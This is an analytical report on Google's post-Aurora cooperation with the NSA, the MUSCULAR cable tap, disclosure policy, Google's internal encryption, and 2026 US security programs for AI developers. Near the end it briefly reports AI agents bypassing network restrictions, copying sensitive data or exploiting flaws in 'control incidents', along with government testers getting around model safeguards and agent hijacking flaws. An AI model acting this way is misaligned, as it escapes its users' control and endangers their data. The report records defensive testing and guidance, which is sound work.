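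However, Google wasn't entirely surprised. Drummond said the company had "long been concerned" about this kind of snooping. According to the Post's story, reprinted in The Tico Times (2013), Google's head of security engineering, Eric Grosse, had described an "arms race" in which government agencies were among the most skilled players. He said this in September 2013, before the Post approached Google about the tap. Grosse was one of the three employees whom the NSA's director had thanked for their help in 2011. Drummond also didn't accuse the NSA of breaking an agreement, though a secrecy clause might have kept him from mentioning one.

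### What the critics of 2010 feared

Privacy groups had warned against the arrangement as soon as the press reported it. In The New York Times' *Google Asks Spy Agency for Help With Inquiry Into Cyberattacks* (2010), Marc Rotenberg of EPIC said that a secret agreement could affect the privacy of millions of Google's users. Consumer Watchdog's *Google asking spy agency for help* pointed out that the NSA "taps all sorts of electronic communications around the globe". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that the NSA had a history of "secretly exploiting vulnerabilities, rather than fixing them", and wanted a civilian agency to do the job.

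The ACLU's warning came closest to what happened, although it gave no example from this history. MUSCULAR exploited a weakness, the unencrypted traffic between data centers, that an agency concerned only with defense would have wanted Google to fix. But the critics mostly worried about what Google might hand over or let the NSA see, and none of the three warnings mentioned a tap on Google's own lines. The NSA could have tapped those lines even if Google had never asked for help.

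Google could have gone to a civilian agency, the Department of Homeland Security. The New York Times wrote that Google, by going to the NSA instead, was "clearly seeking to avoid" regulation of its services as critical infrastructure. The article cited no source for this motive, and the NSA's knowledge of foreign hackers is enough to explain the choice. Either way, Google knew the NSA was also a spy agency when it chose to work with it.

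### No broken promise

The NSA could argue that helping Google with the Chinese intruders had no bearing on its interest in foreigners who used Gmail, just as a bank that reports a robbery doesn't expect the police to stop investigating its customers. After the leak, the agency said it was focused on "valid foreign intelligence targets only", according to a later version of the Post's story, which the website Bilisummaa reposted. The Post also reported that, according to the MUSCULAR documents, the collection had produced important leads against hostile foreign governments named in them.

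The filters at the site fit this defense. The NSA tried to discard data from Google's advertising system and web crawler, which would be strange if it had wanted Google's business secrets. The Aurora intruders took source code, while the published documents on MUSCULAR describe a search for users' communications. The NSA had to study Google's internal formats, but apparently only to read the messages inside.

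The reported terms of the agreement don't much support the charge of betrayal either. International Business Times' *Google, NSA to team up in cyberattack probe* reported that the NSA wouldn't read users' mail or searches "under the arrangement", and The New York Times likewise reported only what the agreement would permit. Neither article says that the NSA would stay away from Google's users in its other work, and it's hard to imagine the agency promising that about one of the world's largest e-mail services.

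James Lewis, the think-tank expert, had called the NSA's defensive arm "the other side of N.S.A." If he was right to treat it as separate from the arm that collects intelligence, Google's agreement was only with the defensive arm, and the collection arm never promised Google anything.

Lewis's description is less comforting than it sounds, because both sides had the same director, Keith Alexander. He wrote the friendly e-mails to Google's leaders and also ran the agency that was tapping the links. The intelligence about foreign hackers that Google wanted also came largely from the collecting side. The comparison with the police fails because the tapping was secret, whereas police who want a customer's records normally have to show the bank a warrant or a court order, which the bank can contest.

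Google also suffered, even if it wasn't the target. The day after the story appeared, a German journalists' union warned its members not to use Google or Yahoo for research or digital communication, DW reported. A foreign customer has little reason to care whether an agency reading his mail is interested in Google or in him.

So the NSA probably didn't break its word, but only because, as far as the public knows, it hadn't promised much. If the agreement contained a broader promise, this conclusion would change.

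### The conflict between defense and collection

Suppose an NSA analyst had reviewed Google's network in 2010 and noticed that users' mail crossed between data centers unencrypted. An analyst responsible only for defense would have advised Google to encrypt the links, but one responsible for collection would have wanted them left unencrypted. The agency could have given Google bad advice, or none, even if nobody there meant to deceive the company.

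There is no public evidence that such a discussion took place. Google's engineers already knew their links were unencrypted. The NSA could have helped them by warning that intelligence agencies were copying traffic from lines like theirs, but it could hardly have done so without exposing its operation with GCHQ.

The President's Review Group, a panel that President Obama set up in August 2013 after the Snowden leaks, wanted to reduce this conflict. In December it recommended that the NSA become purely a foreign intelligence organization and that its defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, become a separate agency within the Department of Defense. It also wanted different people to run the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's network-warfare organization.

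The panel argued, in a passage emptywheel reprinted, that people who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to see it patched. It also said that staff have more chances to impress senior managers with intelligence from a successful spying operation than with steady defensive work. The experts the panel consulted didn't trust the NSA's commitment to defense, and the panel thought a new agency could help win back that trust.

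The same panel advised the government to urge American companies to encrypt data in transit and in the cloud. If the NSA had given Google this advice in 2010 and Google had applied it to the lines between its data centers, MUSCULAR would have lost most of what it collected from those lines.

Splitting the NSA would have had drawbacks. The panel acknowledged "strong technical reasons" for attackers and defenders to share what they know, because people learn to protect systems partly by breaking into them, but it thought they could keep sharing across two agencies. A separate defensive agency would still have depended on the NSA for the intelligence that made its advice valuable to a company like Google, and the NSA could still have kept quiet about a weakness it was using.

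Before the panel had delivered its final report, Obama's White House announced that one general would continue to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. Rather than split off its defensive arm, the NSA kept it and in February 2016 began to merge the operational parts of its two directorates. Adam Schiff, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, defended the idea, arguing that the line between collecting intelligence and protecting one's own information had almost disappeared, and that a flaw to patch at home was often an opportunity to collect abroad. This is a reasonable case for having the same experts look at both, but it also describes the conflict that worried the panel.

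Supporters of the defensive directorate, which had about 3,000 people, feared that companies would stop working with it if they saw it as part of a collection arm eight times its size. The directorate's head, Curtis Dukes, told FCW (2016) that companies already found it hard to separate defense from collection and "tend to brand us as NSA". Snowden's documents also included evidence that the NSA had subverted a public encryption standard. Dukes wouldn't discuss that claim, but said the agency didn't intentionally weaken such standards and that his directorate depended on them.

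In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate. This gave defense its own leadership again, but under the same director as collection. The change probably makes defensive work more visible to managers, which addresses part of the panel's complaint about incentives, but the NSA still has an interest in leaving some weaknesses unfixed. The agency's website still lists the Enduring Security Framework, the program that Google's engineers had joined, for example on its page for the *Report and Recommendations of The President's Review Group* (2013).

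### Who decides whether to disclose a flaw?

The government has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide together whether to tell a software maker about a newly discovered flaw or keep it for their own use. In 2013 the Review Group recommended that the government normally get zero-day flaws patched quickly, and that it let agencies use one only briefly, in rare cases, for important intelligence and after a senior review.

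The Trump administration published a 14-page charter for the process in November 2017 (Security Today, *Trump Administration Releases VEP Charter to Increase Transparency*, 2017). The charter revealed for the first time which agencies take part and what criteria they use (The Washington Times, 2017). The government was under pressure at the time because it had lost control of some of its hacking tools, which others had used in large attacks.

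The White House's charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*, gives priority to protecting the public by disclosing flaws, but the government still wants to keep a few secret. University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *The New Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process Charter* quotes the argument that the government needs "some select capability" against very capable opponents whose activities might otherwise go unnoticed. The argument has some force, since a government that disclosed every flaw would lose some of its ability to find out what groups like the Aurora intruders are doing.

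This process probably wouldn't have helped Google with MUSCULAR. It covers newly discovered flaws that aren't publicly known, such as the one in Internet Explorer that the Aurora intruders used. Google already knew that its links were unencrypted, which was a design choice, and the agencies exploited this by getting access to a cable. Even if the NSA told a company about every software flaw it found, the company might still not learn that its links were being tapped.

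The 2017 charter appears to be the latest one the government has published, but in 2026 the government added a new channel for handling flaws. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 called for the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity with several other agencies and the AI industry. The NSA's director takes part on behalf of the Secretary of War, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving and ranking flaws from many industries, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

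*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, complained that the June order didn't explain how flaws found by AI would reach the people who have to fix them. The White House has since said that Gold Eagle will deliver this information to defenders in government and business. NSA guidance now also urges software suppliers to run programs for receiving reports of flaws. But Gold Eagle gives the NSA a role in a body that collects flaws found by others, so companies will want to know whether the agency may use a flaw to gather intelligence before its maker has fixed it.

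### How the dates compare

The MUSCULAR site started operating in July 2009, months before Google discovered the intruders and asked the NSA for help. The agencies therefore got access to the cable without the 2010 agreement. This rules out the simplest story of betrayal, in which Google let the NSA in and the agency used that access to set up the tap.

The later dates are less favorable to the NSA. This table compares the contacts known from the Schmidt and Alexander e-mails, and from the accompanying messages to Sergey Brin, with the earliest dated signs of relevant collection.

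| Date | Contact between Google and the NSA | Collection |
|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2011 | Alexander thanks Brin for three employees' work that year | |
| 13 January 2012 | Brin writes that he looks forward to the following week's meeting | |
| 29 February 2012 | | The NSA filters out address books from Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail |
| 28 June 2012 | Alexander invites Schmidt to a classified briefing on mobile threats | |
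| July 2012 | | Yahoo begins the transfers of whole mail accounts that the site collects |
| 17 July 2012, if the time stamp is legible | | Somebody captures an internal Google sign-in message |
| 8 August 2012 | Planned date of the briefing, which Schmidt and Brin can't attend | |
| 9 January 2013 | | The NSA counts the records it received in the previous 30 days |

The February entry comes from the NSA's notes on reducing the volume of its collection. It is weak evidence about Google's links, because the notes refer to webmail in general and don't identify the source of the address books. By then Google encrypted Gmail connections by default, so its internal links are a possible source, but the NSA could also have collected the address books from users who connected without encryption.

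The July message is much more important. If the time stamp is right, somebody captured it 19 days after Alexander wrote to Schmidt and three weeks before the planned briefing. If the message came from MUSCULAR, as the surrounding slides suggest, the NSA was reading Google's internal traffic the same summer it was asking for Google's help.

This doesn't show that Alexander was deceiving Google when he wrote. He ran a very large agency and may not have known which companies' formats its analysts could decode. But the overlap makes it harder to accept the claim that Google dealt only with "the other side", because Google's leaders had been dealing with the person in charge of both sides.

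### Did Google's defensive information help with the tapping?

To understand the traffic, the agencies had to decode Google's internal formats. They could have learned about these formats from a Google engineer or from documents handed over during a review of the company's software. The Aurora investigation could also have involved some of these details.

The most suspicious detail is the name Gaia in the Google message captured in 2012, though the name alone is no evidence that the NSA analysts who helped Google passed information to those collecting its data. The analysts might have learned how Gaia worked during the Aurora investigation, since the intruders had reportedly stolen its source code. But a sign-in message between Google's servers would probably mention Gaia however the agencies had learned to read it.

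The NSA could probably decode Google's formats without inside help, as it had apparently done with Yahoo's mail transfers. Its analysts were also still calling the captured Google message a new protocol more than two years after the reported agreement.

No public evidence shows that information Google gave for its defense helped the NSA or GCHQ tap its links or decode the traffic. The indirect evidence points somewhat against this, but it doesn't rule out that a network diagram or a few pages of documentation saved the analysts some time.

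Records of what Google gave the NSA would be the best place to start. If those records included descriptions of Google's internal formats or cable routes, the next step would be to check whether the people who built the MUSCULAR decoders received them. Development notes for the decoders could settle this by naming their sources, or by showing that analysts had worked out the formats from captured traffic. The text of the agreement would show whether such sharing was allowed, but not whether it happened. An inspector general with access to both sides of the NSA could compare these records, but a member of the public probably can't get them, because the courts have let the agency refuse even to say whether it has an agreement with Google.

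## What did Google change, and did it stop working with the NSA?

After the Aurora intrusion, Google encrypted Gmail connections by default, stopped trusting computers just because they were on its office network, and set up teams to track attackers and look for software flaws. After the Snowden disclosures of 2013, it rushed to encrypt the links between its data centers, a project it had approved the year before. Google didn't permanently stop working with the NSA. In 2022, one of its top executives said publicly that the company had worked with an NSA center.

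### Gmail's default encryption

On 12 January 2010, the day it announced the intrusion, Google also said it was turning on HTTPS, which encrypts web connections, by default for all Gmail users. Schillace (2010), in *Default https access for Gmail*, explained that users had been able to choose HTTPS since 2008 and that Google had left it optional because encryption could make mail slower. The rollout was still under way, which may be why EPIC dated the change to 13 January.

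The intrusion probably brought forward a change that Google was already considering. Schillace didn't mention the intruders, whom Google had detected only about four weeks before he wrote, but he said the company had been studying the trade-off between security and speed for several months. EPIC and a group of security researchers had also been pressing Google about the issue since 2009.

HTTPS wouldn't have stopped the Aurora intruders, who got in through an employee's browser, or the outsiders who had stolen activists' passwords. Users could turn HTTPS off until March 2014, when Google made it compulsory.

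### Access without a trusted office network

Google's bigger change after Aurora was to its own corporate network. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, described the old approach in a speech as "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle" (Walker, 2022). The network had strong outer defenses, but an intruder who got past them had wide access inside. The Aurora intruders reportedly used that access to get from an employee's computer in China to the source code in California.

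Google called its new approach BeyondCorp. In *BeyondCorp*, Ward and Beyer (2014) wrote that the company was getting rid of its privileged internal network and moving its corporate applications to the internet. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, 2019) explains that the network an employee connects from no longer determines which services they can use. Access depends on what Google knows about the employee and their device, and Google's systems check and encrypt every request, not just the first login.

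Suppose an intruder cracks a developer's password, as the Aurora attackers did at several companies. On a traditional network, the intruder could log in through the virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that lets employees into the office network from outside, and then explore that network. Under BeyondCorp, the code repository would also check whether the request came from a device Google trusted for that developer, so the password alone shouldn't be enough.

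If the intruder controls the developer's own laptop, his requests may look legitimate until Google notices a problem with the machine. Even so, he should be able to reach only what that developer is allowed to use. These protections depend on accurate records of people and devices, and Tishbi and colleagues warned that bad data could leave a company more vulnerable.

Walker presented BeyondCorp as a lesson from Aurora. Tishbi and colleagues didn't mention the intrusion and gave more ordinary reasons. By 2011, more employees were working from home, cafés and buses, where the VPN was a nuisance, and contractors in the office needed access to only some systems. Tishbi and colleagues also worried that people kept bringing compromised laptops inside the perimeter. Both accounts could be true, since Aurora could have persuaded executives to pay for something that engineers wanted anyway. Google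 took several years to put most of the basics in place.

### Google's own threat trackers and flaw hunters

In January 2010, Google needed outsiders to tell it who had broken in. It set up its Threat Analysis Group that year, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, which reported that the group had grown to 55 people and could deal with more than 270 threats from government-backed hackers. In *Protecting users from government-backed hacking and disinformation*, Shane Huntley (2019) described the group's daily work as finding and defeating such threats and warning the people they target. Huntley, who helped found the group, was still at Google in 2026 as chief technology officer of its threat intelligence organization, according to the speaker page of CYBERSEC, a conference in Taiwan.

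The warnings help people like the activists whose accounts outsiders had accessed in 2009. Walker said that Google pioneered such warnings after Aurora and had since sent thousands. The group also makes Google rely less on the NSA for threat intelligence, though it probably still needs some from the agency. Google can see attacks on its own users and products, while the NSA can also intercept what the attackers say to each other.

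Walker counted Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown software flaws, among the responses to Aurora, but Evans (2014) announced it in July 2014, four and a half years after the intrusion. Evans didn't name Aurora in his post, although he mentioned attackers using zero-day flaws against human rights activists and for industrial espionage, which fits Aurora. He also wrote that users should be able to browse the web without fear that a "state-sponsored actor" was monitoring them, and he made no exception for American agencies. Project Zero therefore looks like a response to both Aurora and Snowden.

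Evans promised that the team would report each flaw to the software's maker and "no third parties", then publish it later, usually once there was a patch. The NSA isn't known to have made a similar promise when it reportedly offered to review Google's products in 2010. Under Evans's rule, Google gives the NSA no early notice, though the software's maker could still tell the agency.

Google also expanded its defenses against intruders on its own network. Google's *Meet the hackers keeping you safe online* describes a complete overhaul after Aurora that cost billions of dollars. It mentions a team that responds to intrusions and a "red team" whose job is to break into Google so the company can fix the weaknesses the team finds.

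### When did Google encrypt the links?

Google approved encrypting its data-center links in 2012 and sped up the work in June 2013, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald (2013). Eric Grosse, the security chief who had taken part in the NSA's industry program in 2011, discussed the work publicly in early September. This was more than seven weeks before the Post revealed MUSCULAR, so Google wasn't reacting to that story. In *Google now encrypting data to deter NSA snoops*, Smith quotes Grosse calling the effort a matter of "personal honour".

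Google sped up encryption of the links between its data centers because of the controversy over PRISM. This is a little odd, since PRISM uses legal demands, which this encryption doesn't affect. But Google was trying to show customers that it protected their data, and it could encrypt the links without waiting for Congress. The encryption also happened to be the right defense against MUSCULAR, which tapped those links.

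The 2012 approval supports Google's later claim that it had long been concerned about such snooping. But it doesn't show that Google suspected the NSA in particular, since experts told the Post that China, Russia, Britain and Israel also had sophisticated government hackers.

It isn't clear when Google finished encrypting the traffic between its data centers. In September 2013, the Post reported that the work should be done soon, "months ahead" of plan, according to The Verge Today's *Google encrypting data nsa government surveillance*. By the end of the year, Techdirt reported, some of Google's security engineers had announced that the company now encrypted this traffic. The firmest date is 20 March 2014, when Google said in a post by Lidzborski (2014) that it encrypted every Gmail message, "100% of them", moving between its data centers. He wrote that Google had made this a top priority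 after "last summer's revelations". His statement covers only Gmail, so other services could have taken longer.

Google was also laying its own undersea cables. Sanger and Perlroth reported in *Google is encrypting more data as it moves between servers* that it had started doing so to cut costs and extend its influence, but now also wanted more control over where customers' data went. They wrote that American technology companies, after years of cooperating with the government, were trying to thwart Washington as well as Beijing and Moscow, partly to keep customers in countries such as Brazil and Germany. Owning a cable means fewer outside companies can give an agency access to it. But the cable still comes ashore in some country, where the government may be able to tap it or order somebody to help, so Google still needs encryption.

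### How Google's encryption works

Google protects its internal traffic with a system called Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS). Engineers started developing it in 2007, according to Google Cloud's *Application Layer Transport Security* (2017), yet the NSA could apparently still read an internal Google message in July 2012. One possible explanation is that Google hadn't yet extended ALTS to its links, or was using an ALTS mode there that detects tampering but leaves messages readable. The 2017 paper doesn't give the date when Google began encrypting traffic on long-distance lines.

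When a mail service in Iowa sends a copy of a message to a storage service in Finland, each service proves its identity with a certificate, a digitally signed file from Google's internal certificate authority. A service's identity stays the same whichever machine it runs on. In the 2017 design, every production machine also had a list of who could issue certificates for which identities. If an employee made a certificate naming herself as the network administrator, it would fail this check even if it was signed.

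The two services then exchange messages, in a step called a handshake, to check each other's identities and agree on a secret. The service in Iowa sends its certificate and a list of the encryption methods it supports. The service in Finland checks the certificate, chooses a method and sends its own certificate back.

Each service computes the secret, so neither has to send it. Both start from the same public point *G* on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points can be added together under a defined rule. Iowa has a private number *a* and sends the point *aG*. Finland has a private number *b* and sends *bG*. Iowa then computes *a*(*bG*) and Finland computes *b*(*aG*), and both get *abG*. Someone tapping the line sees *aG* and *bG*, but there is no known practical way to work out the private numbers from them with today's computers.

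Both services use this result and a record of the handshake to derive their session secrets, including the key that encrypts the traffic. In the 2017 design, they derived two more secrets. One let them resume a later session more quickly. Each service used the other to compute a short code, which it sent to its partner to prove that it had reached the same result. An impostor who had copied Finland's certificate but didn't have *b* couldn't produce the right code.

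The services can now encrypt the message. According to Google Cloud's documentation, last updated in April 2025, ALTS encrypts all traffic by default with AES-128-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. There are 2^128 possible keys, too many for anyone to try. Earlier, Google sometimes used only the tamper check inside a data center. According to Google (2017), its systems automatically added encryption whenever traffic left a physical boundary Google controlled. Dark Reading's *Google Sheds Light on Data Encryption Practices* reported that Google by then regarded its long-distance network as "only semi-trusted".

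Where available, special network cards now do the encryption instead of the servers' main processors. The current documentation doesn't cover the very fast connections between the chips in Google's AI supercomputers, which are separate from these networks.

### What would a tap see now?

If the agencies tapped the same line today, they would copy mostly encrypted data, which their filters couldn't search for selectors such as a target's e-mail address.

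A tap could still reveal which internal services were talking to each other. Google Cloud's 2017 paper acknowledges that ALTS doesn't hide this, because the handshake messages aren't encrypted. Anyone watching the line could also see roughly how much data the services exchanged and when. That might show that a sign-in service in one country was busy, but not whose account it was checking.

An agency could also store encrypted traffic and later steal the service's private key, which might let it decrypt anything recorded while that key was in use. The 2017 design limited the damage by replacing keys often, about every two days for many services.

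A large quantum computer would be a more general threat, because it could work out the private numbers in the elliptic-curve method. *Securing tomorrow today*, by Kölbl, Misoczki and Schmieg, explains that Google therefore added a second method to the handshake, one that experts expect to resist such computers. An attacker has to break both methods. According to Google (2024), the company has used this kind of protection internally since 2022. It kept the elliptic-curve method because the newer ones were less tested, and researchers had already broken several candidates with ordinary computers.

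### Which defense stops which attack?

This table compares Google's defenses with five ways of getting at its data. Implanted software has two rows because it matters where the software runs.

| Attack | HTTPS for Gmail | ALTS | BeyondCorp | Google's security teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive tap on a cable | Protects mail between the user and Google | Protects data between data centers | Protects employees' connections | Little effect |
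| Telecom operator that helps an agency | Works, because the operator has no keys | Works, because the operator has no keys | Works for employees' connections | Little effect |
| Stolen employee password | No effect | No effect | Usually stops it, unless the thief also controls a trusted device | May notice the intruder |
| Implanted software on a router | Keeps passing mail unreadable | Keeps passing data unreadable | Keeps employees' traffic unreadable | May find the flaw that let it in |
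| Implanted software on a server or laptop | No effect, because the data is readable there | No effect, for the same reason | Limits what an infected laptop can reach | May find the flaw or the intruder |
| Legal order to Google | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

ALTS now also encrypts traffic inside a data center by default, as the EFF had suggested. This protects the traffic from malware on the routers and switches there, but not from malware on a server that has to decrypt the data to use it.

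Agencies that can't read the data on a cable can still hack into individual computers, which the Press Herald described as one of their most common tactics. They can also try to obtain encryption keys or weaken encryption standards. Christopher Soghoian of the ACLU thought the NSA would get into any system it really wanted to enter, and said the point of encryption was "making dragnet surveillance impossible". This seems right, because hacking takes effort for each target, so an agency has to be choosier than it was with MUSCULAR, which copied everything on a line to find a few useful messages.

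Encryption also pushes the NSA towards legal demands. On 19 March 2014, the day before Google's Gmail announcement, the NSA's top lawyer, Rajesh De, told the government's civil liberties panel that PRISM was "a compulsory legal process", as APR (2014) reported. He said the agency collected data with the "full knowledge and assistance" of the companies. This described PRISM fairly, but not MUSCULAR.

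### Yahoo, Microsoft and the letter to Congress

Yahoo was further behind than Google. The Sun Journal noted that Yahoo hadn't announced any plan to encrypt its data-center links when the MUSCULAR story appeared. Its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, announced new encryption about two weeks later and cited the reports of NSA surveillance. Yahoo also planned to start encrypting users' connections to Yahoo Mail by default in early 2014, four years after Gmail did.

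By mid-December 2013, Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter had also said they would encrypt the links between their data centers. Microsoft had reason to worry because MUSCULAR's targeting software also supported its accounts. Facebook said it had started some of its encryption work before the leaks. *Angry Over U.S. Surveillance, Tech Giants Bolster Defenses* (2013) quotes the cryptographer Paul Kocher as saying that companies were now doing things that "everybody knew they should do" but hadn't got around to.

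Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Yahoo, Apple and AOL also lobbied together, writing to members of Congress the day after the MUSCULAR story appeared. Their letter repeated arguments that several companies had already made in lawsuits seeking permission to publish more about the government's requests for user data. Publishing more about these requests would help customers judge programs like PRISM, but it wouldn't reveal anything about a tap like MUSCULAR, because the agencies didn't send Google a request.

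### Cooperation after 2013

Google was openly working with the NSA by 2022, but it's unclear whether it had ever stopped. In his speech that July, Walker said that "in recent years" the company had worked with the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the agency's main office for defensive work with companies. He didn't give exact dates, so Google may have avoided working with the NSA for some time after the leaks. He also didn't describe what each side provided, or mention any rule to keep Google's information from the parts of the NSA that collect intelligence.

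By 2022, Google was working with other government agencies as well as the NSA. It had joined the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a group of companies and agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to protect critical infrastructure and coordinate the response to major incidents. That agency is civilian, and in 2010 the ACLU had wanted Google to get help from a civilian agency instead of the NSA. Google had also worked with an FBI task force against foreign influence operations.

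Google also had more business reasons to stay on good terms with the government. It had just created Google Public Sector, a division to support its work with US agencies. Walker called Google "a proud American company", a very different tone from the outrage its chief legal officer had expressed in 2013. He told the story of Aurora at length but didn't mention MUSCULAR.

Walker said in the speech that after Aurora, Google "worked with the US Government to share threat vectors and vulnerabilities", meaning the attackers' ways in and the flaws they could use. He thus confirmed on the record part of what anonymous sources had told reporters. He didn't say which agency received the information, so the speech doesn't confirm the agreement with the NSA.

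Walker also thought companies could rely too much on sharing information. He said they needed secure products as well as intelligence, and that the most useful thing they could do was replace outdated systems. Google's own history supports him, because knowing more about Chinese hackers would not have protected its unencrypted links from the NSA and GCHQ.

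## What help do AI developers now get from their home agencies?

US agencies test AI developers' unreleased models, and since June 2026 the NSA has had orders to help developers protect their most advanced technology from theft. Developers can decline both the testing and the help. The government has published a fairly clear list of what the NSA may offer, but it has said much less about what the NSA learns from the companies it helps.

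The most valuable thing a spy can take from an AI developer is usually a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. A rival can also imitate a model without breaking in, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation.

Some of the agencies' programs have new names because President Trump ordered executive agencies in late September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains. The NSA's AI Security Center became the Super Intelligence Security Center, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most published documents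 still use the older names.

| Channel | What the developer gets | What the government gets | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's AI Security Center | Threat intelligence, joint security exercises, help with vetting staff and protecting data centers | Not specified; presumably details of the company's models and defenses | Yes |
| Early access under a June 2026 executive order | A decision on whether a model's hacking ability puts it in a special category, and some test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Yes |
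| CAISI | Test results and security advice | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards or none | Yes |
| Planned information-sharing center for AI | Warnings from the government and other companies | Warnings from developers | Presumably |
| FBI | A criminal investigation of a break-in | Evidence from the company's network | Usually, unless a court orders the company to hand over evidence |
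| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Guidance, and help with serious attacks | Details of the attack | Generally |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Test results | Access to models, sometimes before release | Yes |

### The NSA's offer

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023, after an NSA study identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a danger, according to SecurityWeek. The center is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, the NSA office that Google said in 2022 it had worked with. In September 2024, Kristina Walter, the head of that office, told The Washington Times (2024) that it had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with important AI companies.

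In June 2026, Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the NSA and several other agencies until early October to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may cover threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, personnel vetting, the physical and digital security of data centers, and research that companies can't do alone. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the partnerships as new, although the NSA had been recruiting AI companies for nearly two years.

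Some of this help would be hard to buy from a private security firm. If the NSA learned from an intercepted message that a foreign intelligence service was trying to recruit an engineer at an AI company, it could warn the company before anything was stolen. The government can also check an employee's foreign ties more thoroughly than most employers can.

But the NSA can't give much of this help without learning about the company. To vet personnel, it has to know who works there and probably who can reach the weights. To advise on a data center's security, it has to know how the site works and where it is weak. The memorandum sets no rules for what the NSA may do with this knowledge, so any limits would have to come from other law or from the agreement with each company. The 2010 agreement with Google raised the same problem.

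The NSA's description of the center also suggests that the government's interests come first. According to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among military suppliers. An AI developer is a partner in that mission, and it benefits because the government wants to use its models safely. The NSA calls its approach "Intel-Driven collaboration", which fits its older claim that its defensive work depends partly on what it learns by spying.

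Some of the help is public, and developers can use it without giving the NSA anything. In October 2026 the NSA (2026), CAISI and other agencies published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions its user didn't intend. For example, an agent might get around network restrictions, copy sensitive data to another system or exploit a flaw to gain access. The advice is useful, but it covers incidents caused by the developer's own model, so it doesn't replace threat intelligence about foreign spies.

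### Early access to unreleased models

The NSA also decides which models deserve special attention for their hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of 2 June that also set up the vulnerability clearinghouse, calls them "covered frontier models". The NSA's director uses a classified test to designate them, after consulting other officials. Developers can ask whether a model qualifies and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out using this scheme to require a license for new models.

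A developer could learn from the government's tests how dangerous its model is. The developer also gets help choosing the trusted partners, which could be companies that run critical infrastructure and need time to fix their systems.

The benefit to the NSA may be larger. If a developer hands over a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, the NSA could measure that ability and report back to the developer. It could also use the model to find zero-day flaws in software that foreign governments use, before the trusted partners have had a chance to look for them. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure, but officials and developers must work out what those are. The most important term for a developer is whether the NSA may use the model for anything besides testing.

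The NSA wants more than a quick test. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency had a key role in the testing program. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said it was talking to developers about getting "access to all the models", and the talks were also meant to help the agency acquire the best AI systems faster (ExecutiveGov, *Tim Kosiba*, 2026). The NSA would therefore be both a tester and a customer.

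Kosiba didn't name any companies or confirm that one had given the NSA an unreleased model. It was also unclear whether the early-access scheme was fully running. The White House had told developers that month that the scheme would exclude models whose weights anyone can download.

### Testing by the Commerce Department

CAISI, part of the civilian National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact for AI companies and has a longer record of working with them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024, when it had a different name, and have since renegotiated them, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

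NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* gives the best official account of what developers hand over. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, because refusals of dangerous requests would keep evaluators from seeing what a model can do. The benefits to developers that NIST mentions are information-sharing and voluntary product improvements.

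OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways around its models' safeguards, which led it to redesign some of them. Neither example involved a foreign agency trying to steal model weights.

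Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said CAISI adds "technical, scientific and national security expertise" to the company's own tests (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). Google declined to comment further on its agreement, and xAI didn't respond. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, pointed out that CAISI has far less staff and computing power than the companies, so the partnerships could also give it resources it lacks.

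Anthropic and OpenAI have also approached the government outside these agreements. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic briefed senior US officials on Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments and banks, and OpenAI said it was making its most advanced models available to vetted parts of government. Both companies were giving the government information or capability, and neither company's statement describes receiving threat intelligence in return.

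A developer might prefer CAISI because it isn't a spy agency. OpenAI and others argued publicly that a civilian agency should do the evaluations that the June order gave to the NSA, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, an overview by Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The ACLU wanted something similar for Google in 2010.

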